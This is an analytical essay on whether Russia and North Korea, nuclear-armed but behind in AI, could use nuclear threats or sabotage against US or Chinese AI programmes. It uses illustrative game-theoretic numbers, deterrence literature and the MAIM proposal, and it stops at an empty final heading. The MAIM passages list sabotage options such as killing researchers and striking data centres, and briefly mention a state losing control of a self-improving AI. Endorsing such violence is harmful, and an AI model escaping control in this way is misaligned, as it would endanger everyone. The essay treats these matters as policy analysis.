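# Nuclear-Armed States Behind in AI: Could Military Threats Make Up for the Gap?

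## The idea, and how far behind Russia and North Korea are

Russia can destroy any city in the United States with nuclear weapons, and North Korea has tested missiles with the range to reach most of them. Neither country can build an AI model close to the best American or Chinese ones. If AI becomes a main source of economic and military power, both states will be at a disadvantage but still dangerous because of their nuclear weapons. Could a state in that position use its weapons to stop a rival's AI programme, slow it down, or threaten it until the rival shares the gains, and would the rival believe the threat?

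Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, along with the computing power needed to train and run them. An AI laggard is a state well behind the leaders in frontier AI. Most countries are laggards, but only a few of them have nuclear weapons. Of those few, Russia and North Korea have the strongest reasons to consider using nuclear threats to make up for the gap.

### Threatening with a different weapon

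The political scientists Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, define cross-domain deterrence as threatening one kind of action to discourage a different kind. A government might, for example, threaten to answer a cyberattack with economic sanctions or a military strike. The domains are the places where armed forces operate (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), and it often makes sense to treat nuclear weapons as another domain.

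The practice is ancient. Sparta tried to deter Athens with its army, while Athens tried to deter Sparta with its navy. The term came from the Pentagon. The publisher's description of *Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a later book edited by Gartzke and Lindsay, dates the concept to the end of the George W. Bush administration, when American commanders began to worry about their satellites and computer networks. China had tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007, and Russian cyberattacks had hit Estonia that year and Georgia the next. In 2010 the Defense Department convened a working group, the Cross-Domain Deterrence Initiative, and gave its academics and industry experts classified briefings on the new dangers. By Lindsay and Gartzke's account, uncertainty troubled them most. Nobody had enough experience of the new weapons to know what a given move with them meant, so one side's attempt to calm a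 crisis might provoke the other to strike first. It was also unclear how anyone could credibly threaten military retaliation for a cyberattack that might turn out to be only a nuisance.

Lindsay and Gartzke argue that states change domains because a deterrent that works in one gives the challenger a reason to "design around" it in another. They cite a 1974 book by Alexander George and Richard Smoke for the phrase. In 1940, for example, the Royal Navy stood between Germany and an invasion of Britain. Germany tried to destroy the Royal Air Force so that it could attack the navy from the air, and when that failed, it turned to submarines.

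Means substitution, which is closely related to designing around, is when a state makes up for weakness in one kind of power by making threats with another in which it is strong. *Politics by many other means* (Lindsay and Gartzke 2020) illustrates this with a duel. A man who is good with a foil would rather fight with swords. A less practised fencer may choose pistols, although they make him more likely to die. A third duellist, who cares more about safety than honour, might study his rival's swordsmanship for flaws, sabotage his pistol, or pay a bandit to murder him on the way to the green. A state that is behind in AI has similar options. It can make nuclear threats, as the weaker fencer chooses pistols, or turn to espionage and sabotage, as the third duellist does.

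The United States and China lead in AI and also have nuclear weapons, which limits what a state that is behind can gain by threatening them. Nuclear threats would let Russia compete with the United States on roughly equal terms, but in a contest that could destroy both countries. North Korea would still be far from equal. A rival that thinks the threat is a bluff can also simply keep training models.

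Lindsay and Gartzke describe how states have designed around deterrence in recent decades, mostly by milder means such as island building, aggressive manoeuvres by merchant ships and cyber campaigns. These all stay below the level at which the United States would retaliate with force. They distinguish "vertical" moves, which do obvious harm and risk serious punishment, from "horizontal" moves into areas that no credible threat yet covers. A nuclear threat over AI is about as vertical as a move can be, so by their reasoning a laggard should try theft, sabotage or harassment first.

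### The terms of coercion

Deterrence threatens harm to prevent an action, while compellence threatens harm to make someone stop or undo one. Lindsay and Gartzke give "don't come any closer or I'll shoot" as an example of deterrence and "give me your wallet or I'll shoot" as an example of compellence. If Moscow warned Washington not to build a data centre, that would be deterrence. Demanding that Washington switch off a working data centre or hand over a finished model would be compellence. Much of what a state behind in AI might want would require compellence, because the lead already exists and the leader would have to give something up. The distinction is blurry because states like to present themselves as the defender. A state that is behind could call its rival's next training run aggression and its own threat a response.

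A second distinction is between threats of punishment, which would hurt an adversary for acting, and threats of denial, which would make the action itself fail. In the early Cold War, NATO relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which is punishment. As its conventional forces improved, it could also threaten to defeat an invasion, which is denial. Against an AI leader, threatening to destroy San Francisco would be punishment, while threatening to wreck the data centres or chip factories its AI programme depends on would be denial. A state might attempt the latter without nuclear weapons.

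A threat is credible if the target believes the threatening state would carry it out despite the harm to itself. Lindsay and Gartzke call credibility the central problem of nuclear deterrence theory. A state that fires nuclear weapons at a nuclear-armed rival must expect some in return, so the rival has good reason to doubt the threat. During the Cold War, Europeans asked whether the United States would really risk the destruction of Washington to defend Paris or Bonn. American governments responded by stationing soldiers in Germany who would die in any Soviet attack, which made it much harder for the United States to stay out of a war there. This was a costly signal, meaning an action that a bluffing state would not have taken. Verbal threats are much less convincing because a bluffing state can make them too.

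Lindsay and Gartzke also report a widespread view that nuclear threats are more believable when they defend vital interests, such as a regime's survival, than when they support demands to change the status quo. In minor disputes they have little force. The force of a nuclear threat over AI therefore depends largely on whether the state that is behind sees its rival's lead as a threat to its survival or as another country getting richer, and on whether the rival can tell which. Whether the rival can tell needs to be tested separately.

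The weapons must also be able to survive an attack and still be used to retaliate, which is called second-strike capability. A counterforce attack aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. States usually protect these forces by hiding them. A missile submarine can stay hidden for months, and a mobile launcher on land can keep moving. If an AI lead helped a rival find those submarines and launchers, the state behind in AI would also lose the nuclear threat it was relying on to make up for the gap.

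### The AI gap in late 2026

Computing power is the easiest part of AI to count, because it comes in chips that cross borders. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Russia and North Korea share the remaining 18% or so with every other country, including Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe. The United States and China also account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to the writer Dror Poleg's analysis of Epoch AI's database of notable models.

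China is a distant second in hardware. A showpiece Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026. China still counts as a leader because of its models and researchers. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the AI world as bipolar. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented.

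Russia is far behind in the chips needed for AI. In 2022 the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan cut off its supply of advanced chips. A Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, carried in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, found that by 2024 Russian imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI had fallen 84% from their pre-war level, and that 92% of the remaining imports came through China and Hong Kong. Middlemen can get around the ban, but only in small quantities. An anonymous expert linked to Sber, the state-owned bank that leads Russian AI development, said that Sber had obtained 9,000 graphics processors in the first three years of the war, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Russia, With Tokens*. Microsoft acquired 500,000 in 2024 alone. The Sber figure is hearsay, but even if the true number were ten times higher,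 Microsoft would have acquired more than five times as many in a single year.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, a country that kept buying the same amount of computing power each quarter would quickly fall behind, with its share of the new supply shrinking to a sixteenth of its starting level in three years. Russia has also lost some of the computing power it had. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit the data centres that house the three supercomputers of Yandex, Russia's main internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that those machines run on Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

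Russia will not be able to make its own advanced AI chips soon. Its industrial plan aims for 28-nanometre production by 2030, but that technology dates from 2011, and the leaders in AI use 3-nanometre chips. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a machine that its Russian manufacturer unveiled in December 2025 as the country's most powerful AI platform. It runs on Intel processors and takes up to twenty Nvidia accelerators, all banned from export to Russia. Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, and the head of Sber (formally Sberbank) said in May 2026 that he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on them. Sber must outbid ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for these chips, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026).

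Russia's models reflect the shortage. Even on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate the answers of competing models, the best Russian model ranked 25th in late 2025, behind older releases of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Russian businesses also seem to find the domestic models lacking. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the text that customers processed on its AI platform, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek handled another third, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which cites the business daily Kommersant.

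Russia is also short of people and money. Russian officials count at least 100,000 information-technology specialists who left in 2022 and have not come back. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. A British analysis, KCSI's *If You Can’t Beat Them, Steal*, puts Russia's AI research capacity at a twentieth to a thirtieth of the American or Chinese level, with its top university 213th in the world for AI research output. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, thinks the root cause is weak property rights and courts that cannot restrain the state, which predate the war. The most successful Russian technology firms now operate abroad. One of them, Nebius, was set up by the founder of Yandex, is based in the Netherlands and sells computing power to Microsoft. If Kiselev is right,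 ending sanctions would help Russia get chips but do much less to fix its shortages of people and money.

The most quoted estimate is that Russia lags three to five years behind the United States and China. It comes from the website of a government AI office attached to the Higher School of Economics, a Kremlin-aligned university in Moscow, and Sokolov reports it from December 2025. It covers only generative AI, which produces text and images. Taken literally, it means that Russia at the end of 2025 was roughly where the United States had been between late 2020 and late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Russians can use more advanced AI than that, since they can run recent Chinese models. But the estimate seems plausible for what Russia could build unaided, and a state body has little reason to exaggerate the lag unless it hopes for money to close it.

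Battlefield AI is a partial exception. Russia's V2U reconnaissance drone uses a small Nvidia module to navigate without satellites, and Russian artillery units use AI that combines intercepted signals to find and target Ukrainian drone operators. These uses need less advanced chips, which are easier to smuggle. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that for tasks requiring language models, Russian forces adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. So although Russia lags at the frontier, it is a capable user of less advanced AI, which should make the frontier gap somewhat easier for Moscow to tolerate.

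In 2017, President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. On 26 November 2026, he revised this and said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, according to the Russian news outlet RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). He may believe it, or he may be playing down the models because Russia is behind. Either way, the statement makes it a little harder for him to claim later that a rival's newest model is worth a nuclear war.

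North Korea can safely be placed well behind Russia, though how far behind is a guess because there is little to measure. No North Korean model ranks among the leading ones, and United Nations sanctions have barred other countries from selling it machinery and electrical equipment since 2017, so any advanced chips it has must have been smuggled in. The distance between the two hardly matters for coercion, since neither country has a realistic path to the frontier on its own.

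### The arsenals

The ranking in nuclear weapons is quite different. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700, China 600 and North Korea perhaps 50. Russia spreads its weapons over submarines, bombers, silos and mobile launchers, and few analysts doubt that enough would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker. North Korea has fewer weapons and fewer ways to hide them, so its ability to retaliate after a first strike is uncertain. It is still adding to its forces, and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, sees no sign that Pyongyang is interested in slowing its development of nuclear-capable missiles and other delivery systems.

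New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026 and has no successor. Russia is now free to build more warheads, but they would probably add little to any threat over AI. Lindsay and Gartzke observe that above a certain threshold, extra destruction adds little to damage that is already horrendous. Russia passed that threshold decades ago, but it lacks a way to make a country leading in AI believe that it would accept its own destruction over a technology.

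The other nuclear-armed states fit the description less well. France and Britain are American allies that can buy advanced chips. India, which Segal counts among the "middle AI powers", hopes to gain by spreading AI through its economy. Israel depends on American support. Pakistan is as far from the frontier as any of them, but it keeps its weapons to deter India and has no obvious dispute with either AI leader that a nuclear threat would settle.

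## When a threat of force against an AI lead would be believed

A threat is believable if carrying it out would leave the threatening state better off than doing nothing. For a state behind in AI, that depends on how much it has to fear from the rival's lead, how likely a strike is to end that lead, and how likely a strike is to start a nuclear war. The model below combines these three factors. Nobody knows their real values, so the model uses invented numbers, only to show how the factors trade off against each other.

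### The laggard's decision

Let q be the chance that the lead ends in domination of the laggard, and let L be what domination would cost it. A laggard that does nothing has an expected loss of qL. (Estimates of q vary widely, and a later section discusses them.)

Suppose instead that the laggard strikes. There is a chance e that the strike escalates to nuclear war, which costs the laggard C. If the strike does not escalate, there is a chance s that it stops the rival's AI programme, and the laggard then loses nothing. If the strike neither escalates nor stops the programme, the laggard still faces the expected loss qL. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if

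eC + (1 − e)(1 − s)qL < qL

Under pure punishment, s = 0. A nuclear attack on San Francisco would kill a great many people, but an AI programme with data centres across the country could survive it. The condition then becomes eC < eqL, and the chance of escalation, e, cancels out to leave C < qL. Because q cannot exceed 1, the threat fails whenever nuclear war is worse than domination, even if domination is certain. Nuclear war is almost surely worse for a country as a whole, but it may not be for its ruler. A dictator who expects to lose his power and perhaps his life either way might see little difference between C and L.

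A threat to strike is easier to believe when the strike might work. Suppose C = 100, L = 60, s = 0.5 and e = 0.1. If q = 0.3, the laggard's expected loss is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1 from striking and 18 from doing nothing, so it slightly prefers to do nothing. If q = 0.6, its expected loss is 26.2 from striking and 36 from doing nothing, so it would strike.

### The leader's decision

Even a believable threat can fail, because the leader may decide to take its chances. Suppose the leader gains V = 40 from its programme and loses D = 100 in a nuclear war. If it knows that the laggard will strike, it goes on only if

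(1 − e)(1 − s)V > eD

If s stays at 0.5 and e is 0.1, the left side is 18 and the right side is 10, so the leader continues. If e rises to 0.2, the two sides become 16 and 20, so the leader stops. But the laggard's threat is then credible only if q exceeds about 0.56.

| Chance of escalation (e) | Leader's expected gain if it goes on | Leader's expected loss from nuclear war | Leader's choice | Laggard would strike only if q exceeds |
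| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 19 | 5 | Goes on | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 10 | Goes on | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 20 | Stops | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 30 | Stops | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 40 | Stops | 0.95 |

A risk high enough to coerce the leader also makes the threat harder to believe, because the laggard would bear that risk too. If q is 0.6, coercion works only when e, the chance of nuclear escalation, is between about 0.17 and 0.22. No government could estimate that chance so precisely, let alone control it.

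If the strike becomes more reliable and s rises to 0.9, a 4% chance of escalation is enough to stop the leader, and the laggard's threat is credible at any q above about 0.07. A dependable way to wreck data centres would therefore help a laggard more than extra warheads would. This is part of the appeal of sabotage, which the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal relies on.

A smaller arsenal weakens the laggard's position. Suppose its weapons could do the leader only 40 units of damage instead of 100, as might be true of North Korea compared with Russia. With s back at 0.5, the leader would stop only if the chance of escalation exceeded a third, and the laggard would accept that much risk only if q were above about 0.83.

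### What the model leaves out

In the model, the leader knows the laggard will strike. A real leader would be unsure, which weakens the threat. Let b be the leader's estimate of the chance of a strike. With e = 0.2, continuing the programme is worth 40 to the leader if no strike comes and −4 if one does, for an average of 40(1 − b) − 4b. This average is above zero unless b exceeds about 0.91, so the leader would have to be nearly certain of a strike before it gave up the whole programme.

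The laggard could try to remove the doubt by announcing that it regards the lead as a mortal danger. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows why this may achieve nothing. In his model, one state decides how much to take from another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. If the second state can announce anything without penalty, it will always make whichever announcement leads the first to take least, so the first learns nothing from it. A laggard that puts q at 0.1 has the same incentive to announce a mortal danger as one that puts it at 0.9.

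Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to say this even if it did not mean to fight.

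Costly signals make a threat more believable than words alone. Fearon lists five common kinds: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making it politically damaging at home to back down. Actions that create a real risk of war easily count as costly signals, so attempts to prove resolve can make war by miscalculation more likely. A state behind in AI that moves missile launchers out of their garrisons shows that it is willing to run risks, but not which AI development would make it fire.

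The model also leaves out reputation. Fearon points out that a state may fight a war it expects to lose to show others that it would be hard to subjugate in future, and he gives Finland and the Chechens as examples. A laggard with q at 0.3 might therefore strike after all if it thought that backing down over AI would invite territorial demands. But a state that fights a nuclear war may not survive to benefit from the reputation it gains.

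The model's last omission is partial concessions, since its leader must choose between keeping its whole programme and giving it all up. Allowing them helps the laggard. Suppose the laggard asks for something worth only 10 of the leader's 40, such as access to models or a limit on their military use. At e = 0.1, the leader can expect 30 if it agrees, 40 if it refuses and is not struck, and 8 if it refuses and is struck. It should agree if it thinks the chance of a strike is above about 31%, and the laggard's threat is credible once q passes 0.30, provided the concession would remove the danger. A modest demand therefore has a much better chance than a demand to stop, though both sides must trust the bargain.

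### Promises the leader could not keep

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should usually be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. If Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war, both countries would do better to split what they are disputing roughly in proportion to their strength. Following Fearon, the essay gives two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, as in 1914, or they may be unable to commit to the bargain.

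The commitment problem is especially serious when one side is about to become much stronger. In the earlier case where q = 0.6 and e = 0.1, the laggard expects to lose 26.2 if it strikes and 36 if it waits. If the leader promised enough restraint to cut q to 0.4, the laggard's expected loss would fall to 24, so accepting the promise would be better than striking. The leader would also gain, since a strike would reduce its expected payoff from 40 to 8. But a leader that later achieved dominance could break its promise, and the laggard could no longer stop it. A laggard that foresees this may attack now, even though both sides would have preferred the deal.

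Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rival's growing power can make war rational only if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use that power later. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, explains several situations that Fearon treated separately, including preventive war and pre-emptive attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the idea to a state nearing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that both of Fearon's causes of war, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

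This reasoning gives a laggard a recognizable motive to attack, which should make its threats more believable. But a laggard that wants concessions must also persuade its rival that it will not attack if it gets them. McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, stresses that a threat needs an implicit assurance, since "one more step and I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. An AI leader that paused might expect a new ultimatum when it resumed, or a strike during the pause. If it expects to be threatened or attacked whether or not it pauses, it may prefer to speed up.

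There is also reason to doubt that a well-armed state that is behind in AI would feel this pressure strongly. McCallion argues that when two states can destroy each other, the balance of power matters much less for their security than it did before nuclear weapons. Russia can lose ground economically and militarily and still deter an invasion. If it attacked to stop a rival's AI lead, it would be risking its survival to avoid a danger that its arsenal already protects it from, unless that lead threatened its ability to retaliate. North Korea's arsenal protects it less well, so it has more reason to fear a rival's lead, but it can also threaten less damage.

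### Leaving something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed another way around the credibility problem in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes his example of two mountain climbers tied together by a rope. If one threatens to jump unless the other does as he says, the other has good reason not to believe him. But the first climber can move closer to the edge or lift one foot off the rock, and then both might fall although neither wants to. The second climber may give in just to end the danger. A History News Network article describes this as using probability to divide a threat that seems indivisible.

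States can create such a risk by putting nuclear forces on high alert, moving them out of their bases or giving junior commanders permission to fire. The laggard's inequality still applies, but s now stands for the chance that the leader gives in, and e for the chance that the crisis escalates out of control first. Schelling's idea therefore removes the worst defect of the punishment threat. A government might halt its AI programme out of fear of missiles, even if the missiles could not stop the programme themselves.

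The outcome then depends on which state will accept more risk. With the same illustrative figures, the leader would accept up to a 29% chance of nuclear war if it expected the laggard then to give way. If the laggard expected the leader to give way, it would accept up to 36% if q is 0.6 but only 18% if q is 0.3. The laggard would prevail only if q were above about 0.48 and the leader knew it.

Time is a further difficulty, and seems to be a worse one for AI than for the crises Schelling had in mind. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, but an AI programme lasts years, and a government that agreed to halt one could restart it in secret. A laggard would therefore have to keep up the danger for a long time or recreate it repeatedly. If an alert carried a 1% chance of accidental war each month, the chance over two years would be about 21%, and the laggard would run the same risk as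 the leader.

### Automated retaliation

Even when nuclear forces are on high alert, a person must still decide to fire and can choose not to. Automating the launch would remove that choice. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car. A computer does not factor in the damage of a nuclear war unless it is programmed to.

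The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation during the Cold War. Its system, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. Some form of the system may still be active. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call it fundamentally defensive because it existed to guarantee retaliation after an American first strike. They worry that a state could use a more automated version to support aggression.

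Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to see whether such a threat would work. In their scenario, Russia invaded Estonia in 2030, and President Putin publicly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

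The first experiment, in September 2023, assigned each of 800 British citizens to read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human-controlled threat. They also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human-controlled threat. Even so, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing the line.

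Schwartz and Horowitz recruited about 1,060 citizens for the second experiment, in February 2024. They removed a sentence that might have exaggerated the contrast by saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment matters most for foreign policy because its subjects were 117 members of Parliament. In October 2024, each MP read both versions in random order. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, so automation did not make the threat noticeably more credible. Yet they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody can bargain with. Alternatively,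 the MPs may have thought an automated system would give them a better excuse to back down.

Explicit wording by itself raised respondents' expectations of nuclear use. All of them had considered a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 version of the paper, 35% of the public in the first experiment thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat. Among MPs, the average estimate of its likelihood rose only from about 34% to about 39%.

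These results are evidence that automation can add some pressure, at least in a survey, but they apply only partly to AI coercion. The scenario stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, which removed the doubt that a real laggard would find hardest to remove. Schwartz and Horowitz say that when the stakes are low, people may not believe that a state has switched such a system on. The choice of trigger is a bigger obstacle. Radar can detect missiles and aircraft, but no sensor can detect that an AI model has become dangerously capable. A system tied to intelligence reports about a rival's training runs would either depend on human judgement again or be prone to terrible mistakes. Even detecting missiles, a much simpler job, has gone wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that was not happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav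 Petrov, decided not to pass the warning on.

Legal barriers to automated nuclear launch are weakest in the countries most likely to want it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American defence law for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. It also cites a late-2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Britain and France have made similar commitments. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Russia has not. North Korean law provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers the country's command system.

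### Limited strikes by a nuclear-armed state

A laggard might also use conventional weapons against the AI programme and keep its nuclear weapons in reserve to discourage retaliation. In the model's terms, it would want a high s and a low e. Bowen (2026), in *Threading the Needle*, studies how this approach has worked in crises between nuclear-armed states and argues that it succeeds only under two conditions. The state making the demand must have a conventional operation that would achieve its military aim while staying limited in area, targets, size and duration. It must also have a strong second-strike capability, so that its opponent cannot credibly threaten to answer a conventional defeat with nuclear weapons.

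Bowen identifies thirteen demands, from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to the war in Ukraine, that states backed at least partly by threatening a limited conventional victory. Five succeeded, and he judges that both conditions held in all five. India's two attempts are a useful comparison because its nuclear position hardly changed between them. In 1999 it drove Pakistani troops off mountain posts on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, and Pakistan withdrew the rest. In 2001–02 it mobilized over 500,000 troops to make Pakistan stop supporting militants, but it had no way to win quickly without a much larger war, and Pakistan met few of its demands.

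The Berlin crises show what happens when the second condition is missing. The Soviet Union could easily have defeated the Western forces in Berlin, but by 1961 it had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles. The United States could not hold the city with conventional forces, so it threatened nuclear war. Khrushchev at first thought no Western statesman would be stupid enough to fight over Berlin. By August 1961 he had changed his mind, and he built the Berlin Wall instead of carrying out his ultimatum.

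Bowen concludes from such cases that states with nuclear superiority often make escalatory threats as a last resort, not because superiority has made them bold. This finding applies only to states that are resisting someone else's demand, have weak conventional forces on the spot, and have a large enough nuclear advantage to greatly limit the damage from retaliation. Russia has no such advantage over the United States, and North Korea is far behind, so neither could count on being believed as Kennedy was.

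Thirteen cases is a small sample, and Bowen coded the conditions himself, which leaves room for judgement. He counts the Cuban missile crisis as a success for the American threat to bomb and invade Cuba, although he calls that option only "somewhat limited". Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. None of the thirteen demands was about stopping a technology. Still, the pattern fits the model. Bowen calls the underlying problem the "power-risk tradeoff", the political scientist Robert Powell's term for the fact that whatever puts more pressure on an opponent also raises the risk of escalation.

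Russia meets Bowen's nuclear condition but not his conventional one. It has no obvious way to destroy America's AI programme with conventional weapons without attacking targets across the American mainland, which would hardly be a limited operation. The United States already has a strong second-strike capability, so Bowen's theory suggests that it could coerce Russia more easily if AI gave it better options for limited conventional attacks.

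## The proposal that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the best-known theory of how states might use force to stop each other's AI programmes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is mainly about the United States and China. But sabotage should also appeal to a state with no hope of winning the race, because a threat to wreck data centres is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city.

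### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if only one state had superintelligence, it could invent new weapons much faster than its rivals and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. They think the most likely route to this position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A state that began a recursion a few months ahead of its rivals might soon be too far ahead for them to catch up. It might also lose control of what it had built, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises would calm them, and say that Russia would not trust American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

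Rivals that feared the project would spy on it and then sabotage it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the proposed escalation ladder. Rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, and end with wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The leader would have a chance to back down at each step. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney gives examples of what these steps might involve. A rival could hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinate leading researchers or fire conventional missiles at data centres. Delaney's most extreme example is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across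 much of the country.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets for now. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. MAIM would deliberately preserve some of this weakness by discouraging states from hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. It also favours building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

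The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state attacks before its rival finishes the project instead of retaliating after a nuclear attack. The threat is to deny the rival success, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also point out that the saboteur can stay anonymous, since repeated breakdowns discourage a rival even if it doesn't know who caused them.

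Delaney notes that the original paper claimed both that MAIM is already the default and that governments should try to make it more stable. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt said more cautiously that they expected MAIM to become the default, which is easier to defend. A month after the paper came out, Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress.

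### A saboteur outside the race

Most of this debate concerns two rivals that both have AI projects to lose. Abecassis sets aside cases in which only one side makes threats, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. Hendrycks and Schmidt, however, wrote in TIME that both Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, "who has little chance of obtaining the technology first", might respond with sabotage if the United States came close to superintelligence. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja add that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

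A state that sabotages a rival's AI project is harder to punish if it has no comparable project of its own. China and the United States can each damage an AI project the other values highly. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, they commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. If Russian hackers ruined an American training run, the United States could attack Russian data centres in return, but Russia would lose little of its power. To do serious harm, the United States would have to hit Russia's banks, power grid or armed forces. A laggard therefore has less to lose from sabotage at first, but it is harder to predict where the retaliation would stop.

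A state that is behind in AI also has less to bargain with. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China agreed to limit its own AI development in exchange. Russia and North Korea have no frontier programme to limit, so a promise to stay behind would be worth almost nothing. They could still offer concessions on something else, such as nuclear arms.

A state that lags in AI also has fewer options short of military action. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which tries to predict how states would behave in a race to superintelligence, points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding equipment or chips, though perhaps only for a few years, until the superpowers built their own supply chains. Russia and North Korea supply nothing as hard to replace, but they have plenty of practice in spying,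 hacking and hiring saboteurs. If those methods failed, their next options would involve missiles.

Delaney notes that China seems unable to fire a long-range conventional missile at the United States without Americans thinking it might be nuclear. An intercontinental missile from Russia or North Korea would also raise fears of a nuclear attack. Russia could fire cruise missiles from submarines instead, but those can carry nuclear warheads as well.

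### Seeing the danger in time

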